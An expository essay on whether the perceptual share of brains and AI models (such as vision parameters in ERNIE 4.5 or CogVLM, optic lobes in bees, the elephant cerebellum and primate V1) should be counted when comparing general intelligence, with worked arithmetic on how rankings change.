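# Whether Perceptual Neural Resources Should Count in Comparisons of General Intelligence

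## What it means to count or subtract perception

Scientists who compare the general intelligence of animals, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems often start with size. They may measure a brain by its volume or number of neurons (nerve cells), and an AI model by its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) or the amount of arithmetic it performs. A good part of that capacity turns light, sound or touch into a description of the world. Researchers have long debated whether to count this perceptual share when comparing brains, and more recently when comparing AI systems. The answer can change which of two systems ranks higher.

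Two Chinese AI models from 2025 show how. The model card for Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 424B A47B Base PT*, which accepts both text and images, lists 424 billion parameters. GLM-4.5, which *GLM-4.5* (2025) presents as a language model for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, has 355 billion according to *GLM-5* (2026), the report on its successor. So Baidu's model is the larger. But Baidu trained the text part first and then added parameters for vision. It also published a text-only version, and the card for *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT* gives that one 300 billion. About 124 billion parameters therefore serve vision, and without them Baidu's model falls behind GLM-4.5. (The GLM figure leaves out the tables that convert words to numbers and back. Those would add about 1.6 billion, too few to matter here.)

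There are three ways to handle the 124 billion. Inclusion compares the total capacity of each system. Subtraction removes each system's perceptual share, measured or estimated, before comparing. Matching compares a system only with the part of the other system that does the same job. For a text task, subtraction and matching give the same figures here, 300 against 355. For a vision task, the figures would differ because matching would keep the vision parameters and drop much of the rest.

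The usual reason for subtracting perception comes from comparisons between animals. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. Bigger bodies may require more neural work, such as monitoring more touch nerves and processing signals from bigger retinas. Honeybees may be a similar case. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, workers have about 810,000 brain neurons and drones, the males, have about 1,150,000, although the workers do the foraging. About 430,000 of a worker's neurons are in the optic lobes, which process input from the eyes.

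### Units of capacity

Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, and a single neuron can have thousands of them, so a neuron count is a rough measure of how much information a brain can process. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, list other factors besides neuron count, including the number of connections, the speed of signals and the variety of neuron types. In mammals, much of the interest is in the cortex, the outer sheet of the forebrain, because only some of its areas deal mostly with one sense.

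Parameters are loosely the counterpart of synapses, since most of them set the strength of a connection inside the model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A model can use far fewer FLOP than its parameter count suggests, because many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one piece of input. Baidu's model and its text-only version each activate 47 billion parameters at a time, while GLM-4.5 activates 32 billion. Removing vision therefore doesn't reverse the ranking when models are compared by active parameters.

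The same thing happens in brains. In *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, Barrett and Godfrey (2026) studied a desert bee whose large males find mates mainly by scent and whose small males find them mainly by sight. They separated the optic lobes from the rest of the brain (the central brain), weighed both parts, ground them up and counted cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. Large males averaged 0.98 million brain cells and small males 0.80 million. Without the optic lobes, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.23 million. But the large males' central brains were still heavier, at 1.24 milligrams against 1.04, so the effect of subtracting perception can depend on whether brains are compared by cell count or by weight.

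### Three meanings of general intelligence

When applied to people, general intelligence usually means *g*. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor behind that tendency. It describes differences between members of one species, so if some part of the brain worked equally well in everyone, that part would contribute nothing to *g*, however much each person relied on it.

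In comparisons across species, the term means something closer to broad ability, or how well an animal copes with many kinds of problem, such as finding hidden food, using tools or learning from others. This is hard to measure. Logan, Avin and colleagues argue in *Beyond Brain Size* that terms like "complex cognitive abilities" are not defined well enough to test. Even tasks that look alike may not measure the same thing. In *Conceptual and methodological issues in comparative neuroscience & psychology*, Willemet points to a large study of self-control in many species, in which scores on the two tasks correlated at only 0.53.

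In AI, general intelligence usually means breadth of task performance. Researchers test a model on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, then combine the scores. Whoever picks the tests also decides how much the ability to interpret pictures counts.

An argument for subtraction under one of these meanings may not hold under another. For example, showing that the size of the visual cortex has nothing to do with *g* would not settle whether to count the visual cortex when comparing humans with crows.

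### The arithmetic of a reversal

Let *T* be a system's total capacity, *P* its perceptual share in the same units, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1. Its counted capacity is then

$$C = T - wP$$

Inclusion sets *w* = 0 and full subtraction sets *w* = 1. A value in between could represent the fraction of the perceptual share that does not contribute to the ability being compared.

In an invented example, system A has 100 units of neural resources, of which 60 are perceptual, and system B has 70, of which 20 are perceptual.

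| Weight *w* | A (*T* = 100, *P* = 60) | B (*T* = 70, *P* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 |

The order reverses at *w* = 0.75. In general the crossing point is the gap in totals divided by the gap in perceptual shares:

$$w^{*} = \frac{T_A - T_B}{P_A - P_B}$$

Here that is 30/40. The ranking can reverse within the allowed range only if the larger system's lead in perceptual capacity is bigger than its lead in total capacity. For Baidu's model and GLM-4.5, with GLM's perceptual share set at zero, the crossing point is 69/124, or about 0.56. If half of the vision parameters help with general tasks, Baidu's model therefore still ranks first, with 362 billion parameters to GLM's 355 billion.

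The formula uses one weight for both systems. An analyst who picks a separate weight for each can produce a wide range of results, so unequal weights need independent evidence.

Small reversals in ranking also need checking against measurement error. In Raji and Potter's counts, the mosquito *Anopheles coluzzii* has about 5,000 more brain neurons than *Aedes aegypti*, but about 4,000 fewer when the optic lobes are excluded. Neither difference is statistically significant. In the same study, the counts for the two parts of the fruit fly brain total about 208,000 neurons, but the count for the whole brain is about 199,000, because the parts and the whole were counted in different animals. The differences between the mosquitoes are well within that kind of error.

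### What subtraction does to scaling claims

Many claims about size concern a trend across systems: performance rises with capacity to some power. Suppose performance grows as *T*^*a*, and the non-perceptual remainder, *R* = *T* − *P*, grows as *T*^*b*. Then *T* grows as *R*^(1/*b*), and substituting gives

$$\text{performance} \propto R^{\,a/b}$$

If every system devotes the same share to perception, *R* is a fixed fraction of *T*, so *b* = 1 and subtracting perception lowers every system's count without changing the exponent *a*. If the perceptual share rises with size, the remainder grows more slowly than the total, so *b* is below 1 and the exponent rises. With invented values of *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.75, it rises to 0.4, so performance appears to increase more with each doubling of the remainder than with each doubling of the total. If the perceptual share shrinks with size, the exponent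 falls.

Constant shares are not a safe default, since Logan and colleagues cite evidence against uniform scaling of brain regions, which they list among the common assumptions of brain-size research. In male desert bees, an extreme case, Barrett and Godfrey found that total cell number grew as brain mass to the power 1.26 and optic lobe cell number as brain mass to the power 1.74, while the number of central brain cells did not change detectably. That puts *b* near zero, where the conversion fails because an ability that improved with total cell number could not be rising with the number of cells in the central brain.

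AI model families can be irregular too. *InternVL3.5* (2025) lists vision and language parameters separately for a series of models that take images. The versions with 4.7 and 15.1 billion parameters share the same small vision encoder (the part that converts images into a form the rest of the model can use), so vision's share falls from about 6% to 2%. The 38.4-billion version has a much larger encoder, which raises the share to 14%. As a result, *b* is about 1.04 from the first model to the second and about 0.85 from the second to the third, so no single exponent for the remainder would fit the whole family. There is also a separate dispute over which parameters AI scaling laws should leave out.

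### When subtraction is sound

Full subtraction gives a fair comparison under three conditions:

1. Researchers can identify the perceptual share.
2. That share does little other cognitive work.
3. The ability under comparison does not depend on it.

The first condition is about knowing *P*. The other two are reasons for setting *w* close to 1.

Baidu's models show that perception can be separable in one generation and not in the next. The 2025 model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends text to one set and images to another, so the vision experts form a distinct block. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that routes inputs to experts without regard to whether they are text, images, audio or video. Researchers could still estimate how heavily images use each expert, but there is no separate block to subtract. In insects, the optic lobes can be removed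 with forceps, but this subtracts only vision. The antennal lobes, which process smell, remain in the central brain, and in the desert bees they are relatively larger in the males that search by scent, so treating what remains as "brain without perception" favours those males.

An older model, CogVLM, probably meets the second condition most clearly. *CogVLM* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) froze a language model of about 7 billion parameters and gave each layer a second set of weights that processes only image input. Without an image, the system behaves exactly as the original language model did, so the vision parameters do no other work. They also add almost nothing to the FLOP count per piece of input, because each piece passes through only one of the two sets of weights, so subtracting FLOP would give a quite different result. Baidu's model meets the condition less clearly, because the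 company reports that text and vision improved each other during the last stage of training, and any improvement to the text parameters would remain in the count after subtraction. Brains are harder still, and researchers dispute whether perception and cognition can be separated in them.

CogVLM also shows what goes wrong when the third condition fails. Its model card, *cogvlm chat hf*, lists 17 billion parameters, 10 billion for vision and 7 billion for language. LLaVA-1.5, a rival from the same year as CogVLM, joins an image encoder to a language model of about 13 billion parameters (*EfficientLLM*, 2025). Its encoder is small, so CogVLM has more parameters in total but fewer for language. Wang and colleagues found CogVLM well ahead on tests with pictures, scoring 41.1 to 33.6 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, and 51.1 to 35.4 on MM-Vet, which mixes several visual skills. Ranking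 the two models by language parameters alone would have put LLaVA-1.5 first. On a text-only exam, the vision parameters would not be used, so it would be fairer to compare only the language parameters.

The two models also differ in training data, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to parameters alone. A more controlled test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Training the full set of added visual weights, instead of only a small adapter between the encoder and language model, raised accuracy on questions about photographs from 73.8 to 80.0. But replacing the 4.4-billion-parameter vision encoder with one of 300 million lowered accuracy by only one point, so most of the encoder's size made little difference on this task.

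### Broad and narrow definitions of cognition

Some of the disagreement about subtraction is about what "cognition" means. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition, which Logan and colleagues say animal researchers often adopt, covers the mechanisms by which animals "acquire, process, store, and act on information from the environment". It explicitly includes perception, along with learning, memory and decision-making. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines animal cognition in similar terms. On this broad view, subtracting perceptual neurons removes part of what is being compared.

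Narrow definitions of cognition reserve the word for manipulating representations, often of things that are not present. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) includes both narrow and broad definitions. The philosopher Tim Bayne ties cognition to concepts, which a thinker can recombine freely and use when the object is absent. Lars Chittka, who studies bees, says the classical sense of the word implies "offline" processing that goes beyond activity correlated with sensory input. Barbara Webb, who works on insects and robots, defines cognition as the ability to use a model, which excludes a cricket walking towards a mate's song. Willemet similarly wants comparative work to separate sensory and motor abilities, which mainly acquire information and act on it, from cognitive abilities, which interpret it.

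The broad definition suggests *w* = 0 and the narrow one suggests *w* = 1, but neither settles the weight. Even if we accept the broad definition, most visual capacity may be irrelevant when we compare two systems on mental arithmetic. If we accept the narrow one, we still have to find out whether the "visual" neurons also do conceptual work, since Bayne himself counts perceiving as cognitive to the extent that it uses concepts. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist in the same collection, thinks the word "cognition" is only meant to gesture towards a field of study. If she is right, "vision isn't cognition" is a weak reason to subtract the visual cortex, and the case for subtracting it has to rest on evidence about what it does during the task.

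## Elephants, crows and humans: which neurons are counted

An African elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, but few researchers think elephants are more intelligent. Anyone who ranks species by brain capacity therefore has to explain why mass is a misleading measure. Researchers have tried three alternatives. Humans rank higher when brain mass is corrected for body size, elephants rank higher when all neurons are counted, and humans rank higher again when only the neurons in certain parts of the brain are counted.

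| Measure | Human | African elephant | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | about 1.35 kg | 4.6 kg | Elephant |
| Encephalization quotient | about 7 | about 1.3 | Human |
| All neurons | 86 billion | 257 billion | Elephant |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16.3 billion | 5.6 billion | Human |

It would be circular to pick a measure because it ranks humans first and then use it to explain why humans are first. The measures need a separate test, such as whether they predict how well other species do on cognitive tasks.

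### Correcting for body size

The psychologist Harry Jerison made the best-known correction popular in a 1973 book, *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence*. Bigger mammals have bigger brains, but brain mass rises more slowly than body mass. Jerison's encephalization quotient (EQ) divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. With brain mass *B* and body mass *M* in grams, the usual formula is

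$$\text{EQ} = \frac{B}{0.12\,M^{2/3}}$$

A human of 65 kilograms has an expected brain mass of 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 grams. Dividing an actual brain mass of 1,350 grams by this gives an EQ of 7.0. An elephant of 5 tonnes has an expected brain mass of about 3,500 grams, so a 4,619-gram brain gives an EQ of 1.3. The result is sensitive to the body mass chosen, and the same elephant at 3 tonnes would have an EQ of about 1.9. Published values also vary. *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach about growing old, gives an EQ of about 2.0 for living elephants.

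EQ rests on the same point about bigger bodies that supports subtracting perception. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* explains that relative brain size is meant to capture how much brain an animal has beyond its sensory and motor needs. But EQ doesn't measure the sensory share. It uses body mass to estimate a single allowance for sensing, movement and the regulation of organs, so a nearly blind mole-rat and a sharp-eyed squirrel of the same mass would get the same allowance.

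EQ is also a ratio, whereas Jerison's idea of "extra neurons" is about a difference. Jerison thought of a brain as containing the neurons needed to run the body plus a surplus available for cognition, and considered the surplus the better indicator of intelligence. The two can disagree badly. In the example above, the human brain exceeds its expected mass by about 1,160 grams and the elephant's exceeds its own by about 1,110 grams. An EQ gap of more than five to one becomes a near tie. (This is only a rough illustration, since the expected mass is an average for mammals and not the minimum a body needs. Jerison was also interested in neurons, and a gram of brain holds very different numbers of them in different species.)

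The difference matters among primates too. If two species both have an EQ of 2, half of each brain is surplus, which is 50 grams in a 100-gram brain but 200 grams in a 400-gram brain. So a larger primate could have many more extra neurons than a smaller one with the same EQ.

### What predicts test performance in primates

Deaner and colleagues tested the body-size correction directly in 2007 by checking how well eight measures of brain size predicted the general cognitive ability of primate species. They had scored each species' ability in an earlier study, which combined results from many kinds of cognitive task and found that some species consistently did better than others. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, overall brain size and overall neocortex size both predicted the score well (the neocortex makes up most of the cortex in mammals). The measures that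 controlled for body size did not, and changing the statistical assumptions did not alter these results.

Their explanation is that larger primate species tend to be smarter. If that's right, correcting for body size removes some of the difference in intelligence that the correction is supposed to reveal. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have higher EQs than great apes, but great apes behave more flexibly and do better on cognitive tests.

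The result also counts somewhat against a simple version of subtraction, because the neocortex, the supposed thinking part, predicted ability no better than the whole brain did. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, since the sizes of different parts of primate brains tend to rise and fall together, so the two measures would predict ability about equally well. *Comparative tests of primate cognition* (Deaner, 2000) describes other primate researchers who go further and subtract the primary visual cortex (V1) from the neocortex.

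Deaner and colleagues thought some correction for body size was probably necessary. Men have larger brains than women on average without any consistent difference in IQ, and elephants and whales have larger brains than humans. But the researchers claimed that a complete correction is almost certainly a mistake, and they lacked data on enough species to say how large the correction should be.

In 2021 van Schaik and colleagues estimated the size of that correction. They wanted the slope of a line joining animals with the same body plan and cognitive ability but different body sizes. Males and females of one species nearly meet these conditions, provided the sexes are about equally intelligent. Earlier researchers had fitted lines through individuals of a single species, but measurement error made those slopes too shallow by an unknown amount. Van Schaik and colleagues instead took primate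 species in which males are much larger than females, and drew a line between the average female and the average male. Their best estimate of the exponent was about 0.27.

This allowance is much smaller than Jerison's. A tenfold increase in body mass multiplies the expected brain mass by 4.6 with his exponent of 2/3, but only by 1.9 with an exponent of 0.27. Van Schaik and colleagues found that the new measure fitted cognitive tests better than EQ, and they recommended dropping EQ for primates and presumably for other mammals and birds.

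Even with the smaller exponent, the elephant scores slightly higher than the human. The 5-tonne elephant is about 77 times as heavy as the 65-kilogram human. With an exponent of 0.27, it would need a brain 3.2 times as large as the human's to match, or about 4,360 grams, and it has 4,619. Elephants and humans don't share a body plan, so the line wasn't meant to compare them. Still, the calculation suggests that EQ puts humans far ahead of elephants largely because it uses such a large exponent. If that exponent is wrong, something other than body size has to explain the human advantage.

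Evidence from outside the primates is more mixed. MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 36 species two tests of self-control, whose scores correlated at only 0.53, and found that absolute brain volume predicted performance best. But according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, relative brain size predicted which carnivore species could open a puzzle box, although species with larger brains in absolute terms also tended to do better. Part of the trouble is that researchers have had a lot of freedom in choosing a measure. Lefebvre (2012) reviewed 26 primate studies and found 26 different measures of brain enlargement.

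A more basic worry is that brain size might track cognition only because it tracks everything a brain does. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, tested this with measures of the brain's four main functions, which are running the body (measured by body size), processing sensory input, controlling movement, and cognition. Brain size predicted body size most strongly and the other three measures somewhat less strongly, with nearly equal effects. They concluded that primate cognition evolved in close step with sensory and motor abilities. If so, we can't tell from a correlation between total brain size and test performance whether the perceptual part of the brain contributes to that performance or only grows alongside it.

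### The elephant's cerebellum

Neurons are packed much more loosely in some brains than in others, so counting them removes one source of confusion in comparing brains. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues divided the right half of one adult male elephant's brain into 381 pieces. They counted cell nuclei much as Barrett and Godfrey did in bees, worked out what fraction belonged to neurons, and doubled the result to get 257 billion neurons for the whole brain. That is three times the human average of 86 billion.

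The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, held 250.7 billion of the elephant's neurons, or 97.5%. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human figure, although it weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex. Elephant cortical grey matter contains about 3,700 neurons per milligram, compared with about 21,000 in humans.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took this as support for the view that the number of neurons in the cortex explains human abilities. This partly revised their earlier proposal that cognition correlates best with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, a measure on which the elephant would be far ahead of humans.

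Counting only cortical neurons instead of all neurons does not remove perception from the comparison. The cortex contains the main areas for vision, hearing and touch, so many of the neurons counted still serve perception. The count excludes the cerebellum, which is not mainly a sensory organ. Researchers traditionally assigned the cerebellum to movement, and many now think it also contributes to cognition.

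Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, review evidence that the cerebellum contributes to cognition. Patients with damage to the cerebellum show cognitive changes as well as clumsiness, and studies in people link it to working memory, decision-making and understanding what others think. Its wiring also suggests a role in cognition. In capuchin monkeys, separate loops connect different parts of the cerebellum to motor and non-motor areas of the cortex. In great apes and humans, the side parts of the cerebellum that connect to association areas (those classed as neither primarily sensory nor primarily motor) appear to have expanded substantially. Ignoring the cerebellum would exclude about 80% of the human brain's neurons, although it takes up only about 10% of the brain's volume.

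How much of the cerebellum has to be ignored for humans to come first? Taking away the cortex and the 0.7 billion neurons elsewhere leaves about 69 billion in the human cerebellum. Let *w* be the fraction of cerebellar neurons left out of both counts. The two species tie when

$$w = \frac{257 - 86}{250.7 - 69} \approx 0.94$$

So humans lead elephants only if at least 94% of cerebellar neurons are left out, assuming that each one counted contributes as much to general intelligence as a cortical neuron. There is no strong reason to think it does, since most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, tiny cells with about four short branches each.

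A better argument for discounting the elephant's cerebellum is that it has far more neurons relative to the cortex than is normal for mammals. Across the species counted earlier, the cerebellum averages 4.2 neurons for each one in the cortex. The human brain fits this ratio, but the elephant has 44.8. Because the cortex and cerebellum normally scale together, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the elephant's extra neurons handle signals from elsewhere, most likely from the trunk, which is highly sensitive to touch and has no bones or joints to limit how it bends. They also considered the elephant's very low-pitched calls as an explanation. Echolocating bats, which also make unusual calls, count against this, since their cerebella look relatively large only because their cortex has shrunk.

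If the trunk explanation is right, a fair comparison would remove only the surplus neurons. At the normal ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons, an elephant with 5.6 billion cortical neurons would have about 23.5 billion in its cerebellum and about 30 billion in total, compared with 86 billion in humans. Humans would then lead without assuming that the cerebellum does nothing for cognition. But this method discounts each species differently, and the evidence for it is thin. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues present the trunk hypothesis as speculation, and nobody had traced the connections between the elephant's cerebellum and cortex when they wrote. Even if the hypothesis holds, much of the surplus would control movement, so only part of it would be perceptual.

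The elephant's total already excludes one truly sensory structure, the olfactory bulbs, which receive signals from the nose. They contain about 0.9 billion neurons, more than the rest of the brain has outside the cortex and cerebellum. Including them would raise the whole-brain count by less than half a percent, but would raise a count that excludes the cerebellum by about 14%.

### The pilot whale

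Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, great apes and monkeys, but not more than every animal. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, contains about 37 billion neurons.

Human counts vary by method, so the size of the gap between whale and human is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages for the human cortex were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The whale's count is between 1.8 and 3.6 times these averages. The highest count for any individual human in the three studies was 32 billion.

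Pilot whales might be more intelligent than anyone has shown, since it is hard to give them the tests that apes and crows take. Or the number of cortical neurons might matter less than how they connect. Someone who favours subtracting perceptual neurons could also suggest that a large part of the whale's cortex processes echoes. That may be true, but the auditory share would have to be measured. Otherwise, neurons would be classed as perceptual just because removing them ranks humans first again.

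### Small brains with many neurons

Birds pose the opposite problem, because they do better than their brain size would predict. In the cylinder task, a common test of self-control, an animal must reach food inside a transparent tube through its open end instead of striking at the food directly. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that ravens and chimpanzees both succeeded every time, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times larger. Jackdaws did better than gorillas and bonobos, whose brains are 70 to 94 times larger than theirs.

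Neuron counts make this less puzzling. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in parrots and songbirds, the group that includes the corvids (crows, ravens, rooks, jays and their relatives). According to *Bird brains*, these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A higher proportion of their neurons is also in the forebrain, and that proportion rises with brain size.

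The pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, matters most here and includes the cortex in mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* used the counts from Olkowicz and colleagues to compare the pallium with the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for each cerebellar neuron, songbirds 0.98 and other birds 0.7, while mammals have 0.26. If we ignore the rest of the brain, about 62% of a parrot's neurons are in the pallium, against about 21% of a mammal's. A parrot would therefore have about three times as many pallial neurons as a monkey with the same total. Whether to count the cerebellum matters even more when comparing birds with mammals than when comparing mammals with each other.

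AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at whether neuron counts mean the same thing in brains as differently built as these. It gave survey participants descriptions of how four animals behave in the wild, without naming the species. Two of the animals, a bird and a primate, had similar neuron counts. The other two, also a bird and a primate, had about twice as many. Participants generally judged the animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, but the results were mixed. Four species are too few to separate the effect of neuron count from that of their other differences, and the ratings depend on which behaviours field researchers happened to record. The study therefore gives at most weak support for using neuron count as a common scale.

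A much larger study by Sol and colleagues (2022) supports the link within birds. In data from more than a hundred species, it linked the number of pallial neurons to how readily a species invents new behaviours, such as new ways of feeding. Brains that were larger, either in absolute terms or relative to the body, had more pallial neurons. The University of Barcelona (2022) presents this as evidence for the old idea that extra brain tissue allows more neurons to work on cognitive tasks. The finding could also reconcile Jerison with Deaner and colleagues, at least in birds, since absolute and relative brain size may both be indirect measures of the number of pallial neurons.

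But there are clear exceptions, such as parrots. Their brain sizes and neuron densities are similar to those of corvids (crows and their close relatives), yet in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor* they passed only 45% of cylinder task trials, against an average of 96% for corvids. Parrots may be poor at motor self-regulation, or the task may be a poor test of it. They often match corvids on other difficult tests, so I think the task explains more of the low score.

 

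*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) is part of a dispute over whether researchers can estimate the neuron counts of extinct animals and infer their behaviour from them. It points out that both sides agree the correlation between neuron counts and cognitive performance is too loose for that inference. A count may still help explain a broad difference between groups, such as crows and pigeons, even if researchers can infer little from it about any one species.

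### Associative neurons in crows

Total pallial counts still combine neurons used for perception with all the others. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*. They dissected one hemisphere from each of four birds per species, across six species: hooded crows, carrion crows and rooks (all corvids), pigeons, chickens and ostriches. The ostrich was the critical case because it has the largest brain of any bird but is not known for intelligence.

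They treated two regions of the pallium, the mesopallium and the nidopallium, as associative. The mesopallium gets no direct input from the senses, and the nidopallium gets it only in a small zone. They compared these regions with the hyperpallium, which is mostly sensory and especially visual. The table gives their averages for one hemisphere, with the two associative regions added together.

| | Pigeon | Chicken | Ostrich | Hooded crow | Carrion crow | Rook |
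|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of pallium (grams) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Neurons in pallium (millions) | 40 | 62 | 208 | 302 | 336 | 409 |
| Hyperpallium, mostly sensory (millions) | 5 | 9 | 61 | 50 | 49 | 63 |
| Associative regions (millions) | 31 | 46 | 124 | 238 | 272 | 330 |

Corvids have 8 to 11 times as many associative neurons as pigeons, and 10 to 13 times as many neurons in the hyperpallium, the sensory area. Compared with chickens, the two increases are about equal. So a crow's advantage over a pigeon or chicken is not specifically in associative neurons, and these comparisons can't show which kind of neuron matters.

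Comparing corvids with ostriches can show, at least in principle, whether it matters which neurons are counted. Corvids and ostriches have about the same number of neurons in the hyperpallium, but corvids have 1.9 to 2.7 times as many associative neurons. Separating the regions makes the difference clearer but doesn't reverse the order, since corvids already had 1.5 to 2 times as many neurons in the pallium as a whole. With only four birds per species, the clearer difference affects which results are statistically significant. In the whole pallium, only the rook had significantly more neurons than the ostrich. In the mesopallium, all three corvids did, and in the nidopallium, all but the hooded crow did.

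The weakest part of the argument is the evidence about ostriches, whose cognition nobody had tested experimentally. Ströckens and colleagues relied on a survey of 2,608 reports covering 1,018 bird species that recorded no innovative behavior in ostriches. They note that ostriches are common in zoos and on farms, where people would have had a chance to notice such behavior, and they call their low ranking of ostriches a presumption until someone tests it. If ostriches proved as capable as crows, the best case for counting only associative neurons would disappear.

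The line between sensory and associative tissue is also uncertain. The sensory zone of the nidopallium makes up about 7% of its volume, and Ströckens and colleagues couldn't reliably separate it, so their associative counts are somewhat too high for every species. If the share is similar across species, the ratios hardly change. A larger disagreement concerns the boundary between the hyperpallium and the mesopallium. Studies of gene activity assign part of the tissue counted here as hyperpallium to the mesopallium, which would move neurons from the sensory row of the table to the associative one. Ströckens and colleagues kept the older boundaries because they match the connections between regions.

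The subpallium, the lower part of the forebrain, also had many more neurons in corvids, which complicates the idea that only associative areas of the pallium should count. Across the six species, its neuron count correlated closely with those of the two associative regions (*r*² of 0.85 and 0.88) and much less closely with that of the hyperpallium (0.49). The subpallium includes the striatum, which in mammals helps to choose between competing actions and takes part in other cognitive processes. A count restricted to the pallium leaves out the subpallium, much as a cortical count leaves out the cerebellum.

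Ströckens and colleagues also compared the corvids' 200 to 300 million associative neurons per hemisphere with estimates for the prefrontal region of monkeys, which were 68 million in a rhesus macaque and 115 million in a baboon. They predicted fewer than 300 million for the chimpanzee. The bird figure covers two entire regions, whereas the prefrontal region is only one part of a primate's association cortex, so these figures don't show that a crow is level with an ape. The closest bird counterpart to the prefrontal cortex is an area within the nidopallium. Ströckens and colleagues did not count this area separately because its borders are hard to find. A matched comparison would need either that area alone or the whole of the primates' association cortex.

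### Neuron counts and moral weight

Some people who work on animal welfare have also proposed using neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight, meaning how much an animal's welfare should count relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argued against this in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022). It questioned how closely neuron counts track intelligence and whether more intelligent animals matter more. It found little support for the idea that extra neurons produce more intense pleasure or suffering, and no good evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the abilities relevant to welfare. It still suggested combining the counts with other measures. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, the result would depend heavily on which neurons were counted. One elephant would matter as much as three humans on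 a whole-brain count, but about a third as much as one human on a cortical count.

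## Primates: neocortex with and without the visual cortex

Subtraction can be studied more closely in primates than in crows and ostriches, because anatomists have measured the primary visual cortex (V1), a sensory area with clear borders, in dozens of primate species. V1 is the first part of the cortex to receive most visual input. Researchers who subtract it from the neocortex treat the remainder as the part that does the thinking. But the remainder still includes the extrastriate cortex, the visual areas beyond V1, which covers several times as much surface as V1 does.

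### Joffe and Dunbar's subtraction

Subtracting the visual cortex grew out of work on the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in groups. Dunbar (1998) contrasts it with the older view that brains evolved to process factual information about the world. An animal in a larger group has more relationships to keep track of, so the hypothesis predicts that species living in larger groups will have a larger neocortex.

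Joffe and Dunbar (1997), in *Visual and socio-cognitive information processing in primate brain evolution*, tried to find out which part of the brain is responsible for this link. They separated V1 from the rest of the neocortex and compared the size of each part with typical group size across primate species. The size of the neocortex without V1 correlated with group size independently of the other structures they measured. The parts of the visual system closer to the eye did not, and neither did the amygdala, which they associated with emotional cues.

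Joffe and Dunbar interpreted this as a division of labour in which the visual parts of the brain are an "input device" that takes in facial expressions, gestures and visible signs of status. The rest of the neocortex, in their view, is a "processing device" that interprets these cues and connects them with stored information. They thought the processing device mattered more overall, because V1 seems to approach a maximum useful size. Beyond that size, they suggested, sharpness of vision and pattern recognition may not improve much, so further growth has to bring benefits elsewhere. They thought this was especially true of the great apes, including humans. Dunbar and other colleagues later applied similar reasoning to Neanderthal skulls.

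The interpretation goes further than the statistical result supports. V1 and the rest of the neocortex tend to increase in size together, so an analysis of independent effects attributes most of the effect to whichever predicts slightly better. The missing correlation for V1 therefore means that V1 adds little to the prediction once the size of the remaining neocortex is known. This leaves open whether a monkey could manage its social life equally well with a smaller V1.

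### Group size is only a proxy

Group size is also not a test of intelligence. At best it indicates how much social thinking a species has to do, though a species could live in large groups without keeping track of many individuals.

MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested the proxy directly by giving two cognitive tasks to 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task, but group size did not predict performance on the nonsocial one. If this holds across primates, Joffe and Dunbar's result concerns a narrower ability than general intelligence. But six lemur species are a small basis for a claim about all primates.

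The link between neocortex and group size is disputed. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found that both sociality and cognition were consistently associated with absolute brain volume and with neocortex size. *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, a critique of the claim that human groups have a natural limit of about 150, points out that several studies failed to find a significant relationship. It adds that most replications reused the same brain data. Agreement among the 44 analyses is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 44 independent datasets would be.

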